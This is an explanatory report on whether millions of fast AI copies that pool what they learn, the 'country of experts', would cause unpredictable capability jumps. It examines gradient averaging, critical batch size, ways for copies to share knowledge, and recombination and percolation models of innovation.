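# Would a "country of experts" of fast AI minds that share all they learn produce unpredictable jumps in capability?

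## The scenario and the three meanings of a capability jump

The "country of experts" is a scenario in which millions of copies of one advanced AI system, each at or above expert level in most fields, work at many times human speed. The name is a popular variant of "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase used by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. People who repeat it often also assume a hive mind, in which all copies soon know whatever one copy learns. Some then conclude that the copies would make sudden, unforeseeable advances, because they would combine knowledge that human specialists hold separately. Whether that follows depends on what the copies would share and on what counts as a sudden advance.

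In this report, a model is a very large neural network, a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its weights are the numbers inside the network that hold what it has learned, and training uses large amounts of data to adjust them until the outputs improve. Copying a model means copying its weights, so two copies begin with the same knowledge. An agent is a model set to pursue a task over many steps, with tools such as a web browser or a code runner. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems.

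### Amodei's definition

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024 on the good that AI could do, defined "powerful AI" by six properties:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, for example, or write a difficult codebase from scratch.
2. It has every interface open to a person who works remotely (text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard, the internet) and uses them with more skill than the most capable people.
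3. It takes on tasks of hours, days or weeks and works through them by itself, asking for clarification where a good employee would.
4. It has no body, though it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The computers that trained it can run millions of instances, and each instance takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except where it has to wait for the physical world or for other software.
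6. The instances can work on unrelated tasks or join forces "in the same way humans would collaborate", perhaps with some groups trained further in particular skills.

Amodei based the speed range on the AI systems of the time. In a footnote, he estimated that they read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20 seconds. Larger models run more slowly and better chips speed them up, and until then the two effects had roughly cancelled out. These figures cover only reading and writing, while a research project also involves a good deal of waiting.

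In January 2026 Amodei repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* and gave the country a population of 50 million. He asked readers to imagine being a national security adviser when these people, all "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist", appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. He gave two different figures for speed in the same sentence, writing that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans" and that the country would take ten cognitive actions for each one of ours.

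At the lower figure, fifty million copies at ten times human speed would do 500 million person-years of thinking in a calendar year. Speed and number of copies have different effects when every step of the work needs the result of the last. A copy at tenfold speed would finish in one year what would take one person ten, but adding people at normal speed would not shorten the work at all.

### Where the hive mind comes from

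Amodei's sixth property describes ordinary teamwork, in which people talk, write things down and divide the work. His definition does not include copies immediately knowing what the others have learned. The idea of instant sharing comes mainly from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton (2023) wrote in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* that thousands of identical digital agents can study thousands of different datasets and share what they have learned very efficiently by averaging. MIT Sloan also reported him as saying, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it."

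Popular retellings combine the two claims. Quiroz-Gutierrez's Fortune article *Country of geniuses in a data center* (2026) changed Amodei's 50 million capable people into a country "with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners". Hagens (2026), in *A Country of Geniuses*, wrote that the new experts "would all be working in coordination with each other", whereas Amodei described them as cooperating only if needed.

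Fortune's wording changes the claim, because 50 million laureates would bring 50 million different educations and careers, while 50 million copies of one model would start with the same knowledge. The copies come to differ only through what each does and sees afterwards, or through the extra training that Amodei allows for some groups. Pooling, meaning any process that lets other copies use what one copy learns, can draw only on those differences.

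The scenario has four ingredients. Number lets a population try many things in parallel. Speed lets each mind finish a chain of thought sooner. Breadth puts fields such as immunology and statistics into the same mind, so connecting them no longer depends on two specialists meeting. Pooling spreads what one copy learns at work to the others. Amodei's definition includes number, speed and breadth in strong form, but pooling only in the weak form of teamwork. The strong form of pooling comes from Hinton. It helps to keep the ingredients apart because evidence for one often has no bearing on another. If a hundred agents outperform one, that is evidence about number and possibly about pooling. A single model that solves a problem in one field with a method from another shows breadth without any pooling.

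### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms that a greater-than-human intelligence could take. The wiki of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, summarizes his definitions. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (Pablo, *Speed superintelligence*). A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains (Leo and Pablo, *Collective superintelligence*). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (Pablo and Leo, *Quality superintelligence*).

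*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares one person running at ten times normal speed with ten people searching side by side. The fast person would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while the ten people would find it only a bit sooner. Collectives need tasks that split into parts, and communication between the parts adds overhead. According to the guide, Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence is good at different tasks at first (its "direct reach"), but any of them could eventually produce the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same.

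On this scheme, the country of experts is mainly a collective of fast minds. Pooling what they learn would make it a better collective by making communication easier, and Bostrom counts copying and, for at least some kinds of AI, shared memories among the advantages of digital minds. Breadth is harder to classify. For each skill on Amodei's list, some person comes close, but nobody has all of them, and it is unclear whether having them all at once is a difference in quality or merely convenient. Much of the argument for surprises depends on the answer. A commenter on *Machines of Loving Grace* at LessWrong, a discussion forum, objected that Amodei had left out AIs that are "radically smarter, faster, and more numerous than humans", and saw no argument that progress would stop at the level of top humans. Amodei did address this in a footnote. He thinks powerful AI will probably help to build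 still more powerful AI, but that the effect will be smaller than one might imagine because added intelligence brings diminishing returns.

Bostrom's earlier definition of superintelligence, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The same exclusion would apply to a country of experts as a whole if its members only collaborated, even if each member qualified as a superintelligence. It might not apply if they formed a working hive mind.

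### Three things people call a jump

A capability jump happens when capability improves much more in a short time than the earlier trend would suggest. "Capability" can mean a test score, real ability or results in the world, and one can jump without the others.

A jump in scores is the easiest kind to produce. A benchmark of ten-step problems might give credit only for a fully correct answer. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time, with independent errors, solves about 11% of the problems. At 95% per step, it solves about 60%. Someone who watches only the score sees it rise more than fivefold, although accuracy per step has risen by less than a fifth.

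Real ability is what a system can do on fresh tasks of the kind that people care about, regardless of its score on a particular benchmark. Suppose that successive models could complete programming jobs that take a skilled person one hour, then two, then four, and that the next model could complete jobs that take a month. Continued doubling would have led to eight hours, so this would be a jump in ability. People can observe ability only indirectly, through tests and use, so such a jump is harder to establish than a jump in a score.

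Results in the world are discoveries, cures, products and economic output. They can change quickly even when ability stays the same. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), conservatively estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload could fall fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. At some point the job becomes cheaper to do with AI than with people, and a whole industry might switch to AI within a year or two, even if no model has learned anything new. Conversely, a very able system may have little effect for a while if laboratories, regulators and customers work at their usual pace.

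### Fast growth, abrupt change and surprise

An advance is unpredictable if the best available method fails to predict its timing, size or kind. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei says that the technology has advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", but that he does not know whether he would have predicted "the specific direction of code". He is in effect claiming that he foresaw the timing and overall size of the advance fairly well, and its kind less well. He is also recalling his expectations, which is weaker evidence than a dated forecast.

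Growth can be fast without involving jumps or being unpredictable. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends: hardware that gives 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, 2.5 times as much investment, and algorithms that are 3 times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year in "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. At that rate, effective compute grows smoothly by a factor of 1,000 in three years, and anyone who knows the rate can calculate next year's value. A hundredfold increase in one year would be a jump, because the trend implies only a tenfold increase. If AI systems speed up AI research, the growth rate could rise as effective compute grows, but even this growth would follow a formula for as long as it lasted. Genewein and colleagues add that frictions typically bend such curves into an S shape.

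Fast growth magnifies mistakes about the rate. If a forecast assumed that effective compute would grow tenfold a year and it grew only fivefold, the forecast for five years ahead would be 32 times too high. Genewein and colleagues warn for this reason that a median prediction may not be much use for decisions. The size of even perfectly smooth growth can therefore be unpredictable. Smooth growth can also surprise people who have not been following it. At Davos in January 2026, in remarks that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, Amodei said that an exponential seems to go very slowly, speeds up a little, "and then it just zooms past you". Such surprise does not show that the best forecast failed.

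An abrupt change can be predictable. Astronomers can time a total eclipse to the second, even though it darkens the sky within minutes. Amodei guesses that powerful AI would deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, which would be a jump in results compared with the pace of the last century. He may be wrong, but if he is right, he will have predicted the approximate size of the jump without predicting most of the discoveries behind it, since he does not claim to know what they will be.

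### The case for jumps and the case against

One argument for jumps is that people could have made some discoveries long before they did. Amodei's example is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could be used for general gene editing. He thinks that scientists who were smarter and better at connecting existing biological knowledge could make hundreds of such discoveries. If the obstacle has been a shortage of minds that know several fields at once, a country of experts would remove it in every field at about the same time. It would have enough copies to examine every promising pair of fields, and if they pooled what they learned quickly, all of them could build on each discovery within days. *Superintelligence*, a 2009 essay by Bostrom (not the later book of the same title),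 called human brain power arguably the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilization. Existing trends developed under that limit, so they may be a poor guide to progress without it. Forecasters also couldn't say much about what kind of discoveries to expect, because anyone able to name the missing connection would already have made most of the discovery.

Sceptics about jumps can accept that there is a backlog of missed connections and still doubt that AI would find them all at once. The number and speed of AI minds depend on the supply of chips, their breadth can widen from one generation of models to the next, and copies can exchange written notes long before anything like a hive mind exists. Earlier, weaker systems would then find the easier connections first, where everyone could see, and the trend would already be steeper by the time the full country arrived. Genewein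 and colleagues offer some support for this view. They attribute the past decade's gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many incremental changes that add up, and suggest that a series of transformative changes may be a better picture than a single step. Amodei remarks that "smooth trends in anything complex are necessarily made by adding up very heterogeneous components", so a million copies could produce individual findings that surprise everyone while their combined output followed a fairly regular curve. Even he, with some of the highest expectations in the field, is "very skeptical that we can get 100 years in 1 year", because experiments take time and many can't start until an earlier one finishes.

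## How AI copies can share what they learn

Hinton's argument for a hive mind starts from a difference between brains and digital computers. Any digital computer with enough memory can run exactly the same model, so a change to the weights that helps one copy helps them all. Each brain is wired differently, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's. In his 2023 abstract, Hinton extended the point to a kind of low-power analog computer that would learn by exploiting the quirks of its own circuits. Its knowledge would be lost with its hardware unless a newer machine was trained to mimic its outputs, a form of education he called "slow and painful".

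Hinton gave figures in an interview with Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning*. When copies of a model with a trillion weights average what they have learned from different data, each exchange transfers on the order of a trillion bits. A sentence carries perhaps a hundred bits, and people communicate at ten bits a second at best. Hinton concluded that digital copies are "billions of times better than us at sharing". He wrote "millions of times" in the abstract for the University of Bristol's Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture, so he evidently means the ratio loosely.

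Geoffrey Hinton offered an analogy at a conference in Las Vegas: each person in the room could take a course in a different subject, and then "we could average the gradients, and then we'd all know what everybody learned" (Buntz, 2024, *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI*).

### Gradient averaging step by step

The method that Hinton describes repeats one short cycle:

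1. Every copy starts with identical weights.
2. Each copy processes different training examples, and a program measures how wrong its outputs are. This measure is the loss.
3. Each copy computes a gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly.
4. The copies exchange their gradients and take the average.
5. Each copy moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, using the average. All have made the same change to the same starting weights, so they are identical again.

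Suppose a weight is 0.50, copy A computes a gradient of 0.4 for it, copy B computes a gradient of −0.2, and each step subtracts a tenth of the gradient. Alone, A would move the weight to 0.46 and B would move it to 0.52. If they average their gradients, they get 0.1, and both move the weight to 0.49. A single machine that worked through both sets of examples before changing its weights would also reach 0.49, but it would take longer. Gradient averaging therefore trains one model faster, and the result is a compromise between the evidence in each copy's examples.

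Hinton's classroom analogy leaves this out. The copies average after every small step, while they are still identical. Students who averaged only after finishing whole courses would already have drifted apart over thousands of steps, and averaging then is a different and less reliable operation.

### What the trillion bits contain

A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each takes up 16 trillion bits, or 2 terabytes, and a gradient at the same precision is equally large. Sending one gradient over a 400-gigabit-per-second link takes 40 seconds. Data centres spread each copy over many chips, and a thousand such links in parallel would cut the time to 0.04 seconds. Copies in different cities with a one-gigabit-per-second connection would need almost four and a half hours.

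Most of those bits carry no new knowledge. A gradient has a trillion entries whether it comes from one sentence or a library. Suppose a copy reads a million tokens (the word fragments that language models work with) at about 16 bits each. The text is 16 million bits, and the gradient is a million times longer. Yet an identical copy could compute the same gradient from the text, so the gradient can't contain anything about the world that isn't already in the text or the shared weights. Sharing the gradient saves work because the other copies benefit from the text without processing it.

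Comparing what copies read with what people hear is fairer. If a thousand copies each read a million tokens in a 40-second cycle, their shared update draws on at most 16 billion bits of text. A person listening at ten bits a second takes in 400 bits in that time. The ratio is 40 million, which fits Hinton's "millions" better than his "billions". This ratio is an upper limit, because text is repetitive and one small update absorbs little of it.

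Averaging also dilutes rare examples. In a batch of a million examples, one that only a single copy saw contributes a millionth of the average. This does no harm to patterns that recur in every copy's data, but in the popular picture of a hive mind, one copy discovers something that all the others need. Trainers can repeat such an example or give it extra weight, but only if someone has noticed that it matters.

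### A benefit that today's trends already include

Engineers call gradient averaging across machines data parallelism. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (the same Amodei, then at OpenAI) called it "a very common source of parallelism in deep learning". They credited large batches with letting developers train models with massive amounts of data and computation in a reasonable time, a batch being the set of examples used for one update. Hinton uses data parallelism to explain why existing chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person.

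The progress that forecasters extrapolate already includes the benefit of gradient averaging. Anyone who projects those trends forward and then adds extra progress because AI copies share what they learn is counting the same gain twice.

Hinton expects the advantage of sharing to grow once agents act in the real world. A computer can run recorded data through one network very fast, but an agent waiting for a reply or a chemical reaction can't speed it up. One copy running day-long experiments gets one result a day, while 10,000 copies with enough equipment get 10,000. Past trends are a weaker guide to this kind of pooling, because most of what language models have learned so far came from recorded text.

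### How many copies can usefully learn at once

A gradient from a few examples is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise, whose variance is inversely proportional to the batch size. While the batch is small, doubling it nearly doubles the progress that each step makes. Once batches are large, two random ones give almost the same gradient, so the second adds little.

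McCandlish and colleagues turned this into a formula for the progress that one step can make:

progress = maximum progress × 1 / (1 + noise scale / batch)

In its simplest form, the noise scale is the total variance of the gradients from single examples, divided by the squared length of the true gradient. Averaged over a whole training run, the formula yields a trade-off between time and data. For a fixed level of performance:

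steps = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch / batch)

examples = minimum examples × (1 + batch / critical batch)

The critical batch size is the minimum number of examples divided by the minimum number of steps, and the theory predicts it roughly equals the noise scale.

| Batch size | Steps needed | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of critical | 11 × minimum | 1.1 × minimum |
| Critical | 2 × minimum | 2 × minimum |
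| 10 times critical | 1.1 × minimum | 11 × minimum |
| 100 times critical | 1.01 × minimum | 101 × minimum |

Increasing the batch to ten times the critical batch size takes ten times as many copies and 5.5 times as much data, and it cuts the number of steps by 45%. Adding copies can't reduce the number of steps below the minimum, because each step has to start from the weights that the last one produced.

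McCandlish and colleagues admitted that their derivation rests on "many unfounded assumptions", and tested its predictions on eight tasks. The noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about an order of magnitude. That batch ranged from tens of thousands of examples for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to millions for the video game Dota 2. The noise scale also rose as a model improved. More copies can therefore usefully learn in parallel when the task is harder or the model is better.

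Later work has supported the shape of this curve better than the shortcut for finding the critical batch. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights. They fitted the number of steps with a constant plus a term that shrinks as the batch grows, which is the 2018 relation written differently. They found that the critical batch depends mainly on the amount of data. In their fits, doubling the model and its data together raises the critical batch by 39%, compared with 6% for doubling the model alone. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) likewise finds that the number of steps to a given loss, as a function of batch size, hardly changes with model size.

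Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch directly. They took saved stages of OLMo, an open language model, at 1 billion and 7 billion weights. From each stage they trained several branches with different batch sizes on 2 billion tokens, then looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably worsen the loss. The critical batch was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. Merrill and colleagues note that the 2018 derivation assumes a simpler update rule than developers use. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) therefore treats the simplified noise scale as "a useful intuition" rather than an exact estimator. Merrill and colleagues also used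 their direct measurements to train the smaller model with 43% fewer steps and a slightly better loss, by starting with small batches and doubling them as the critical size grew.

The same limit appears in reinforcement learning, in which copies of a model attempt tasks and learn from scores. These copies are closer to Hinton's agents because they generate their own experience. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes an ideal range in which a bigger batch reaches the target with the same number of attempts and fewer successive updates, followed by diminishing returns. *Two Clocks* (2026) infers the critical batch from how many more attempts training needs when the batch is eight times larger. If it needs twice as many, the critical batch is six times the smaller batch, and the larger batch needs a quarter as many updates. The paper adds that the result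 also depends on the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), so noise alone does not determine it.

If each of Amodei's 50 million copies contributed one document per step, and the OLMo plateau were the critical batch in the formula, about 41,000 copies would be enough to bring the number of steps within 10% of the minimum. Adding the other 49.96 million would cut the number of steps by at most another 9%. The critical batch would probably be much larger for agents working on hard and varied problems than for a small model reading web text, so far more copies could be useful. Surplus copies could also train as separate specialists, but then they would no longer share one set of weights.

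### Other ways to share

Copies can also share knowledge without averaging gradients at every step. These methods differ in speed, what information they lose, and how similar the copies must be.

| Route | Speed | What it loses | Must copies be identical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient averaging | Every training step | Rare findings, through dilution | Yes, at every step |
| Infrequent synchronisation | Every few hundred steps | Some progress, as copies drift apart | At the start of each round |
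| Merging | Once, after separate training | Changes that conflict | Same design, and usually the same starting weights |
| Retraining on transcripts | One training run, often weeks | Whatever the transcripts leave out | No |
| Shared text memory | Seconds to minutes | Skills that are hard to put into words, and notes that nobody reads | No |
| Exchange of internal states | Seconds or less | Little between identical copies | Yes, unless another network translates |
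| Copying a whole agent | Minutes | What all the other copies learned | They become identical |

Merging means averaging the weights of copies that have trained separately. It can fail even when every copy is right, because weights work in combination. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by two weights in turn, and its task is to multiply by 4. One copy can solve this with the weights 4 and 1, and another with 1 and 4, but their average is 2.5 and 2.5, which multiplies the input by 6.25. Training one copy on chemistry and another on law can also move the same weight in opposite directions, so that averaging cancels what both have learned. Researchers call these effects interference. Starting from the same weights, as the members of a country of experts would, reduces interference because the copies have had less time to find different solutions.

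Infrequent synchronisation lies between merging and gradient averaging. If a training step takes one second and an exchange takes 40, copies that exchange after every step spend nearly all their time waiting. If they exchange once every 500 steps, they spend only about 7% of their time waiting, but they drift further apart the longer each round lasts. Zhang and colleagues studied only copies that synchronise fully and often, so their estimates of the critical batch size may not apply to copies that synchronise infrequently.

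Developers can also train the next model on transcripts of the copies' work. Any model can read a transcript, so the copies do not have to be identical. However, a transcript may not show why an action worked. Genewein and colleagues list high-bandwidth sharing of experience among the advantages of digital minds, but warn that watching another agent's actions can be "causally insufficient" for learning to make decisions. For example, an agent might read a password in a file that the transcript leaves out, then type it. A copy trained on that transcript could learn to type passwords confidently without looking them up. Someone also has to remove the mistakes from the transcripts. In an event report by the software company Workday, Hinton recommends that developers "curate that data a whole lot". He was talking about text from the web, but the advice applies at least as much to the output of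 a million agents.

A shared text memory is a store of notes that every copy can search. At the speeds Amodei estimated, a copy writes a page in 20 seconds and another reads it in two, so copies can share a single finding quickly. But if a million copies each wrote one page a day, a copy would need 23 days to read one day's notes. Genewein and colleagues put reading speed much higher, at several books in seconds. At a thousand pages every ten seconds, a copy could read a million pages in under three hours, but it would still need almost six days to read one day's notes from 50 million copies. Copies would have to choose what to read, as scientists do, and might miss important notes.

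Models could instead share their internal states, the long lists of numbers they compute as they read. A model with 10,000 such numbers per token, at 16 bits each, would send 160,000 bits per token, while the token itself takes about 16. As with gradients, an identical copy could recompute these states from the full text, so the benefit of sharing them is speed and not having to summarize the text. The states affect the receiver only while it keeps them, because its weights don't change. High bandwidth may even be a disadvantage. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by N. Lawrence that slow communication forces people to form compact abstractions, which machines that can send everything might never develop.

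Copying a whole agent, including its memory, preserves everything it knows. Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers could replay many lifetimes of experience to train one specialist and then run many copies of it. But copying does not combine what different agents know. If one copy has learned some immunology and another some statistics, duplicating either does not produce an agent that knows both.

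### What copies learn after release

Deployed language models mostly run with fixed weights. An agent can use what it has seen during a task because the text is still in its context window, but the experience doesn't change the weights unless someone saves it and trains the model on it. Between releases, then, deployed copies share what they learn mostly by exchanging text through notes, messages and shared files.

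Fixed weights have practical advantages. The same weights hold old and new knowledge, so training on new material alone can overwrite what the model knew before (catastrophic forgetting). Giving each agent its own weights also takes far more storage. A million agents with a trillion weights each would need 2 million terabytes, whereas agents with common weights can share the same 2 terabytes. Small add-on sets of weights need less storage, but when many of them are merged, what one has learned interferes with what others have learned.

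Continual learning research studies models that keep learning after release without losing what they knew. In 2024, Loughborough University announced a perspective paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on "Collective AI". According to the announcement, large models such as ChatGPT acquired most of their knowledge in training sessions and were "unable to continue learning". The researchers wanted networks of AI units that would learn for as long as they were in use and share knowledge immediately. They compared these networks to the Borg, the hive mind in *Star Trek*, and expected them to displace models that could neither learn continuously nor share. They also saw a risk that illicit knowledge would spread just as quickly.

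The 2026 sources still treat training and use as separate. Genewein and colleagues say that an ideal learner should be compared with a language model's design together with its training algorithm, not with the trained model. They describe collectives that continuously share knowledge as a possibility for future superintelligence. Hinton, in undated remarks reported by Workday, says that current models lack "fast weights", connections that change quickly during use and then fade. *Two Clocks* and *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* study models that learn from their own attempts, but within training runs in which researchers set the tasks. The method in *Two Clocks* also needs answers that a program can check. Work for users often lacks such answers, and months may pass before anyone knows whether advice was good. These sources give little reason to think that a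 released model's copies were all learning from one another's work through their weights in late 2026, though they don't settle what unreleased systems can do.

### Which routes could be sudden

Gradient averaging should keep producing gradual gains. Developers already use it, extra copies bring diminishing returns beyond the critical batch size, and that size grows smoothly with data. Synchronising less often may let developers link more data centres, which would continue the same gradual trend. Retraining on transcripts would improve capability in steps, one with each new model. Users would notice every step, but forecasters could anticipate the releases by tracking the growing stock of transcripts.

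A shared text memory could produce sudden results without any change in underlying ability. Loughborough's researchers imagine one unit that recognises a cyberattack and prompts the whole network to respond. If one note held the information missing from thousands of tasks, thousands of copies could finish them on the same day. Copying a newly trained specialist could have a similar effect on a whole occupation. The number of capable workers would go from one to a million as fast as the computers could load the weights, though the best copy would be no better at first.

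Continual learning through weights has the most potential for a jump in ability. If a reliable method arrived when millions of agents were already at work, it could be applied to that whole population and its saved records. A year's records from a million agents would hold a million agent-years of experience, which earlier models had been able to use only in part. The gain would be spread over some time, because training takes successive steps and the records would have gaps and need checking. Early versions would probably also work best in areas such as coding, where programs can check the results, and this would give some warning. The date of any jump would be harder to forecast, because it depends on a research advance as well as the number of copies.

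## Theories of how combined knowledge produces advances, and what limits them

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman proposed a theory of how old ideas combine into new ones. He compared research to the work of an agricultural station that crosses existing plants to breed better varieties. The number of possible crosses grows much faster than the number of plants. A thousand ideas give 499,500 pairs (1,000 × 999 / 2) and about 166 million triples. Two thousand give about four times as many pairs and eight times as many triples.

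A successful combination also becomes an ingredient for others, as the light bulb did for the desk lamp and the headlight. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an explainer on this research, works through an example that starts with 100 ideas. Researchers test every pair, 1% of the pairs work, and the successes join the stock for the next round:

| Round | Ideas at the start | New pairs to test | Successes |
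|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1.6 million | 15,720 |
| 7 | 17,591 | 153 million | 1.5 million |

The rule never changes, yet growth looks modest for several rounds and then explodes. In the explainer's next step, each test costs $1 million. The entire US economy of 2020, $21 trillion, could pay for 21 million tests a year, which is more than enough for the sixth round but far too few for the seventh. From then on, progress depends on how many tests people can afford, because they will never run out of pairs. Weitzman's main conclusion is that growth is ultimately limited by our ability "to process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form".

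A country of experts would raise that ability. If it cut the cost of a test to $10,000, the same economy could run 2.1 billion tests a year and finish the seventh round in about a month. But the eighth round would contain 1.2 trillion pairs, so testing would be the limit again. The number of new ideas would jump a hundredfold, from 210,000 to 21 million a year. Anyone who knew how far the cost of testing had fallen could have predicted the size of this jump, but not what the ideas would be.

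Other models in this family produce a sudden takeoff with a less predictable date. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) used one to explain the Industrial Revolution. They argue that people have combined and modified goods in the same way for at least 200,000 years, and that this process was certain to produce a very long period of slow change followed by an explosion, although the century in which it would happen was not certain. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, found that the pattern of growth depends heavily on how quickly inventions age. If old inventions stay available as ingredients, growth can become explosive once conditions cross a critical boundary. AI systems that had read the forgotten literature might bring old inventions back into use and so move the world towards that boundary, but nobody has measured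 how far away it is.

### The burden of knowledge

People can only combine what they know or what they hear from others. The economist Benjamin Jones argued that the growth of knowledge makes this harder, an effect he called the burden of knowledge. Newcomers need longer to reach the frontier of a field, so they specialise more narrowly and rely more on teams. Researchers now finish their doctorates later and work in teams more often, which fits his account.

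Specialists might miss many combinations of knowledge. A person who has mastered three of the thousand bodies of knowledge can combine them in three pairs and one triple. It would take at least 166,500 such people for every pair to be known by at least one person, and 166 million for every triple. Teams help. Ten people who each know three fields, with no overlap, have 435 pairs among them, but 405 of those pairs join fields that different people know, so somebody has to mention the right thing to the right colleague.

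One mind that knew every field would cover all 499,500 pairs of fields, and its copies would not need the years of study that a person does. Its advantage over people would be greater for combinations of three fields than for pairs. If many valuable discoveries need three distant fields, people have probably missed most of them.

The gains may be smaller than these numbers indicate. People choose fields that are obviously worth combining, as they did with chemistry and biology to create biochemistry, so many of the pairs that no one person knows may be worthless, like the explainer's example of "chicken ice cream". A mind that knows every field must also think of the right two at the right moment, which is a separate skill. Today's language models have already read widely in nearly every field, so the country of experts would mainly add depth.

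### How gradual linking could produce a sudden change

Suppose each body of knowledge is a point, and a line joins two points when somebody can use results from one in the other. If the lines are placed at random and average less than one per point, the points form many small clusters. When the average passes one, a single cluster begins to include a substantial share of all the points. Mathematicians call this value the percolation threshold of a random graph.

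A short argument gives the size of the main island. Let S be the share of points that belong to it. A point lies outside only if none of its lines leads there. On average, cS of its lines lead there, and when lines fall at random, the chance of having none is exp(−cS). Therefore:

S = 1 − exp(−cS)

When c is 1 or less, the only solution is S = 0. For a very large number of points, the equation gives these values:

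| Links per field (c) | Share of fields in the main island | Share of pairs that it connects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 18% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 34% |
| 2 | 80% | 63% |
| 3 | 94% | 88% |
| 4 | 98% | 96% |

As c rises from 0.9 to 1.5, the number of links grows by two thirds, while the share of pairs connected by some chain of links grows from almost zero to a third. S starts to rise at the threshold, at first by about two percentage points for each 1% of additional links, rather than jumping. The faster links accumulate, the more sudden this rise would look, and a country of experts might add them very fast. A method from one field could then reach problems in hundreds of others within a short time.

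Economists have used this mathematics to model innovation. Silverberg and Verspagen, in *A Percolation Model of Innovation in Complex Technology*, represented possible technologies as sites in a space, which researchers search at random near current best practice. In simulations reported in the journal version, *A percolation model of innovation in complex technology spaces* (2005), the risk of getting stuck fell and the average rate of innovation rose as researchers looked further from what they already knew, until both effects reached a plateau. In richer technological environments, there was a trough between short-range and long-range search because researchers duplicated one another's work.

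If the radius of search stands for the breadth of a mind, the plateau suggests that extra breadth stops helping at some point. The trough is a worse sign for a population of copies, since copies of one model would tend to think of the same things first. But the simulations also give some support to people who expect surprises. Near the percolation threshold, innovations became extremely unequal in size, and their distribution could resemble a Pareto distribution, in which a few cases make up much of the total. Then even a good estimate of the average size is little help in predicting the size of the next innovation.

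A follow-up model, *Self-organization of R&D search in complex technology spaces*, let firms move to whichever region had shown the most progress lately. Innovations became far more unequal in size than when firms stayed put, whatever settings the economists chose. A million AI agents that read the same notes and rush to the same promising field would behave much like the moving firms. They could produce innovations of unpredictable size even if the world wasn't already near a threshold. But the firms were simulated, and real technologies may not be arranged as they are in the model.

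### Whether real knowledge has a threshold ahead

The random-graph threshold matters only if the average number of links is close to 1 now. At the level of whole fields, the average is probably well above that, since chemists supply biologists with methods and nearly everyone uses statistics. If the average field has three links, 94% of fields are already in the largest connected group, and a fourth link per field adds only four percentage points. Koppl and colleagues place the start of the great takeoff more than two centuries ago.

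The answer may differ for individual findings. Science has produced many millions of them, and most have probably never been useful outside their own specialty, so the average for findings could be below 1. Whether we have already passed the threshold may therefore depend on how finely we divide knowledge, and the theory gives no basis for choosing a division.

The value of a link would also have to come mainly from the chains it completes. If links are useful mostly by themselves, benefits grow in proportion to the number of links. Long chains may be of limited use. If an idea keeps 90% of its usefulness each time it passes from one field to the next, it keeps only about 35% after ten steps. Real links also cluster rather than form at random, so a new link often joins two points that a chain already connected.

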